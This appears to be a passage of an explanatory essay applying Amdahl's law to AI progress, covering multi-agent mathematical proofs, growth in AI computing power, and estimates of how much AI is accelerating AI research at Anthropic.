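By OpenAI's account, some steps came in order. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, only about 38 of the 88 hours remained when it finished. During the effort, OpenAI also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model and used its coding agent Codex to combine the most useful ideas from different groups and pass them on. Turning the finished proof into a form that the proof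 checker Lean could verify took another 17 hours.

The 88-hour figure also excludes earlier human work. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method that focuses on the outside force in the equations. OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

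Anthropic used dozens of agents to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents took 11 days, wrote about six billion output tokens and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. They had an advantage over the Navier–Stokes agents because they could follow a published proof.

A formal proof is also unusually easy to divide. Once the statement of a theorem is fixed, an agent can use it in another proof before anyone has proved it. Agents can therefore work on many steps of a long logical chain at once, so the chain doesn't have to take a long time. A false statement can waste all the work that relies on it, so other agents usually checked that each statement was true before anyone tried to prove it.

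The agents still needed help to coordinate. In early attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records how theorems depend on one another and keeps statements and proofs in separate files.

Even the agents' own plan was a poor guide to how long the remaining steps would take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that on the morning of the fifth day the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but the agents finished it that evening.

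*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had produced the proof again in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast. The agents ran on separate virtual machines because a shared machine had run short of memory, disk space or processing power with only about 100 agents.

The ninefold gain does not measure the effect of adding agents, because the new team also used a newer model and different tools, and it started with 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. A factor of three came from needing only a third as many tokens, and the other factor of three came from raising output from about 23 million tokens an hour to 70 million. The number of agents grew much more than output did, from dozens to 1,000, and each wrote only about 19 tokens per second on average. Some of the agents' remaining time must have gone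 into running Lean.

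## What forecasts of AI progress take from Amdahl's law

Mathematics suits teams of AI agents because it needs little besides reasoning and checking. AI research also needs experiments and training runs, which take time on expensive chips. How fast AI can improve therefore depends on how quickly computing power grows and how much of the research is limited by it. Forecasters approach both questions as Amdahl did, by asking how much the whole speeds up when only one part does.

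### Better chips and more spending

The computing power that buyers add each quarter is the amount they spend multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year, so higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Measured in logarithms, because the two factors multiply, spending accounts for 56% of the growth and better chips for 44%. This fits fairly well with Epoch AI's sales data, in which quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $22 billion at the start of 2024 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, or 76% a year after inflation.

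Growth in the largest training runs depends even more on spending. Their computation has grown fivefold a year and their cost 3.5-fold, so cheaper computation contributed only a 1.4-fold increase a year. By the same method, spending accounts for 78% of the growth.

The next table shows what would happen if either source of growth stopped and the other continued at its recent rate.

| | Both continue | Chips stop improving | Spending stops growing |
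|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold, yearly growth | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Time to grow tenfold | 2.5 years | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
| Largest training run, yearly growth | 5 times | 3.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Time to grow tenfold | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 6.5 years |

If chips stopped improving, a tenfold increase in training runs would take only about five months longer. If spending levelled off, it would take four and a half times as long. Even with spending steady at $60 billion a quarter, the world's stock of AI computing power would keep growing until old chips wore out as fast as buyers added new ones.

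Chips and spending also affect each other. Companies replace working chips partly because newer ones do the same work for less money, so without better chips they would buy fewer replacements. A larger budget would also buy less computation. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year, a developer that now spends $1 billion on a training run would spend $150 billion in four years. That would buy 625 times as much computation if chips kept improving and 150 times as much if they didn't. Few companies could afford that, so spending is a less secure source of growth than better chips.

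The rates in the table can't all continue for long. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of the chips doubles every year. If the largest run needed 1% of one year's chips, the largest run five years later would need 32% of that year's chips.

### A forecast from 2023

In 2023 Constantin asked how the end of Moore's law would affect AI. Constantin modelled the computation in a training run as the product of training time, the number of cores, the speed of each core and utilisation. If the trend at the time continued, that product would grow 631-fold by 2030.

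Constantin also calculated a much lower limit, based on memory. Over 20 years, arithmetic speed had risen 90,000-fold but memory-chip bandwidth only 30-fold. About two and a half months of a six-month training run already went to moving data. By this calculation, computation could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 if developers let that time no more than double. In that case, GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040.

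GPT-6 Astra is a better test than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, because GPT-5 was smaller than the GPT trend implied. GPT-6 Astra used about 47 times as much computation as GPT-4. That is far above the memory limit for 2040, and also above the 631-fold trend, which implied about a 25-fold increase by September 2026.

The memory calculation wrongly assumed that developers could not buy more bandwidth. Each chip has its own memory, so ten times as many chips can read ten times as much data per second, if each has enough work. Memory bandwidth per chip also rose quickly, increasing sixfold between Google's TPU v4 and v7.

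Constantin listed ways around the limit, including FlashAttention, a method that reads memory less often and had tripled the training speed of GPT-2. If such methods loosened the memory limit at least tenfold, Constantin allowed for growth of 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030. Constantin also wrote that developers would need many more chips and far more money to stay on trend, and they have since obtained both.

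### Amdahl's formula applied to AI research

Forecasts of automated AI research raise the same problem of whether the slow part has to stay slow. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

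- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.
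- METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Public models give weaker evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI describes progress at the frontier of its index as linear since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, at 14 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

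Cotra (2026) gives a second number in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the research twelvefold and leaves the rest alone. For the whole to go twice as fast:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/12) = 2

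This gives p = 0.5 × 12/11, or about 55%. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the overall speed-up. The last column shows how fast research could go if AI did its share instantly.

| Overall speed-up | Share sped up twelvefold | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 31% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 55% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 73% | 3.7 |

By this reasoning, faster models could add only about 10% to the current pace at Anthropic. This would be important if the inputs were sound, but each has problems.

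People judge their own productivity badly. In a report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) cites an earlier study whose participants overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. Measuring output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

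Randomised tests are more reliable, but so far they measure something narrower. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The test compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also counts only active work, not time spent waiting for a program to finish.

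AI also accounts for only part of the doubling. If it caused 80% of the increase, it alone raised the pace 1.8-fold, and the share of work it sped up would be 48% rather than 55%.

Amdahl's formula also assumes that staff work and experiments do not overlap, but researchers can plan the next experiment while the current one runs. In a hypothetical project, staff work takes ten days and the experiments alongside it take five, so the project takes ten days. If AI makes the staff work twelve times faster, that work takes less than a day, and the project takes the five days that the experiments need. Progress doubles, which is about what the formula would predict if AI sped up only 55% of the work, even though AI sped up everything the staff do.

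### Compounding gains and bottlenecks

Cotra reaches a similar productivity figure without Amdahl's formula. AI progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the acceleration. Cotra estimates that better methods would need to arrive roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. This is consistent with their having supplied between half and two thirds of progress before. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

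Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. If progress is two to three times as fast, labour must then have become four to nine times as productive. Because each improvement makes the next harder to find, sustaining the faster pace takes a larger gain, perhaps tenfold. This is close to the staff's informal guesses, but the model is rough and the two could agree by chance.

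It also matters whether a gain comes from faster researchers or from more of them. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. In computing terms, AI here is like a faster processor, and new staff are like additional processors. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies the same standard to an earlier claim. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic could do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four hours in every hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this.

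Cotra's square-root rule belongs to a family of formulas in which progress rises with some power of labour. Such a formula can fit the same two observations as Amdahl's and still give very different forecasts. A twelvefold gain in labour doubles progress if the power is 0.28:

| Gain in labour | Progress by Amdahl's formula | Progress by the power formula |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
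| 100 times | 2.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 times | 6.9 times |

In Amdahl's formula, faster staff can't make up for slow experiments, but in the power formula they partly can, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models first. Both effects are plausible, and one pair of observations isn't enough to tell which formula is more accurate.

If labour can keep making up for scarce computing power, better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

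Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, each unit of improvement now leads to a further 0.1 to 0.2 units, which lead to smaller gains in turn. These gains add up to an extra 11 to 25%, and then the process dies out. Naam argues that progress gets harder and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

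Naam wrote this in September 2026 and also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report weakens that point, at least for one company's results on well-specified tasks. The report surprised many other people too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Naam noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and might do so again.

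O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, accepts that staff are working faster but expects the delays to move elsewhere. Researchers can write code and prepare tests in hours instead of days, but they still need cluster time, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works.

Davidson (2026) replies in *Updates from METR report* that AI has already roughly doubled the pace through extra labour without running into a shortage of computing power. In Davidson's view, this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though shortages could still appear later. Amdahl's formula supports both points. A doubling requires that at least half of the work can be sped up, but the total speedup could still be limited to 2.2 times.

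Davidson's argument is weaker if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to do so, because researchers who work faster can use more of it. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether it did, because experiments need computing power of their own. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress on methods is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for research to the power 0.45. Making progress 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labour if computing power stayed fixed, but only 2.5 times as much if computing power also rose 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. However, Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives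 and does not measure it.

If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic has been paying to remove its own bottleneck, which matters for forecasts that use Amdahl's law. In the earlier case, where AI speeds up 55% of the research twelvefold, doing that 55% instantly would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.2. Making the other 45% twice as fast would raise it to 3.7. A company in that position has a strong reason to work on the slow part, as the Sandia group did in 1988 when it found a faster way to load its programs.

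Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how Anthropic expects to deal with them.

Large training runs are harder to work around. If a new model takes a year to develop and three months of that go into one training run, faster research can speed up the cycle at most fourfold. Developers can still improve a finished model with shorter rounds of training between large runs.

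Some methods also bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 FLOPs and four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not benefit from such methods, however fast they worked. Davidson expects this to slow progress only slightly, but the estimate depends on how companies measure their gains, and they haven't published the data.

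Growth in computing power therefore affects the pace of research as well as the size of training runs. By Greenblatt's formula, if research computing grew 2.5-fold a year like chip sales, progress on methods would become about 50% faster each year with the same labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If spending levelled off and only performance per dollar improved, progress would become about 20% faster each year.
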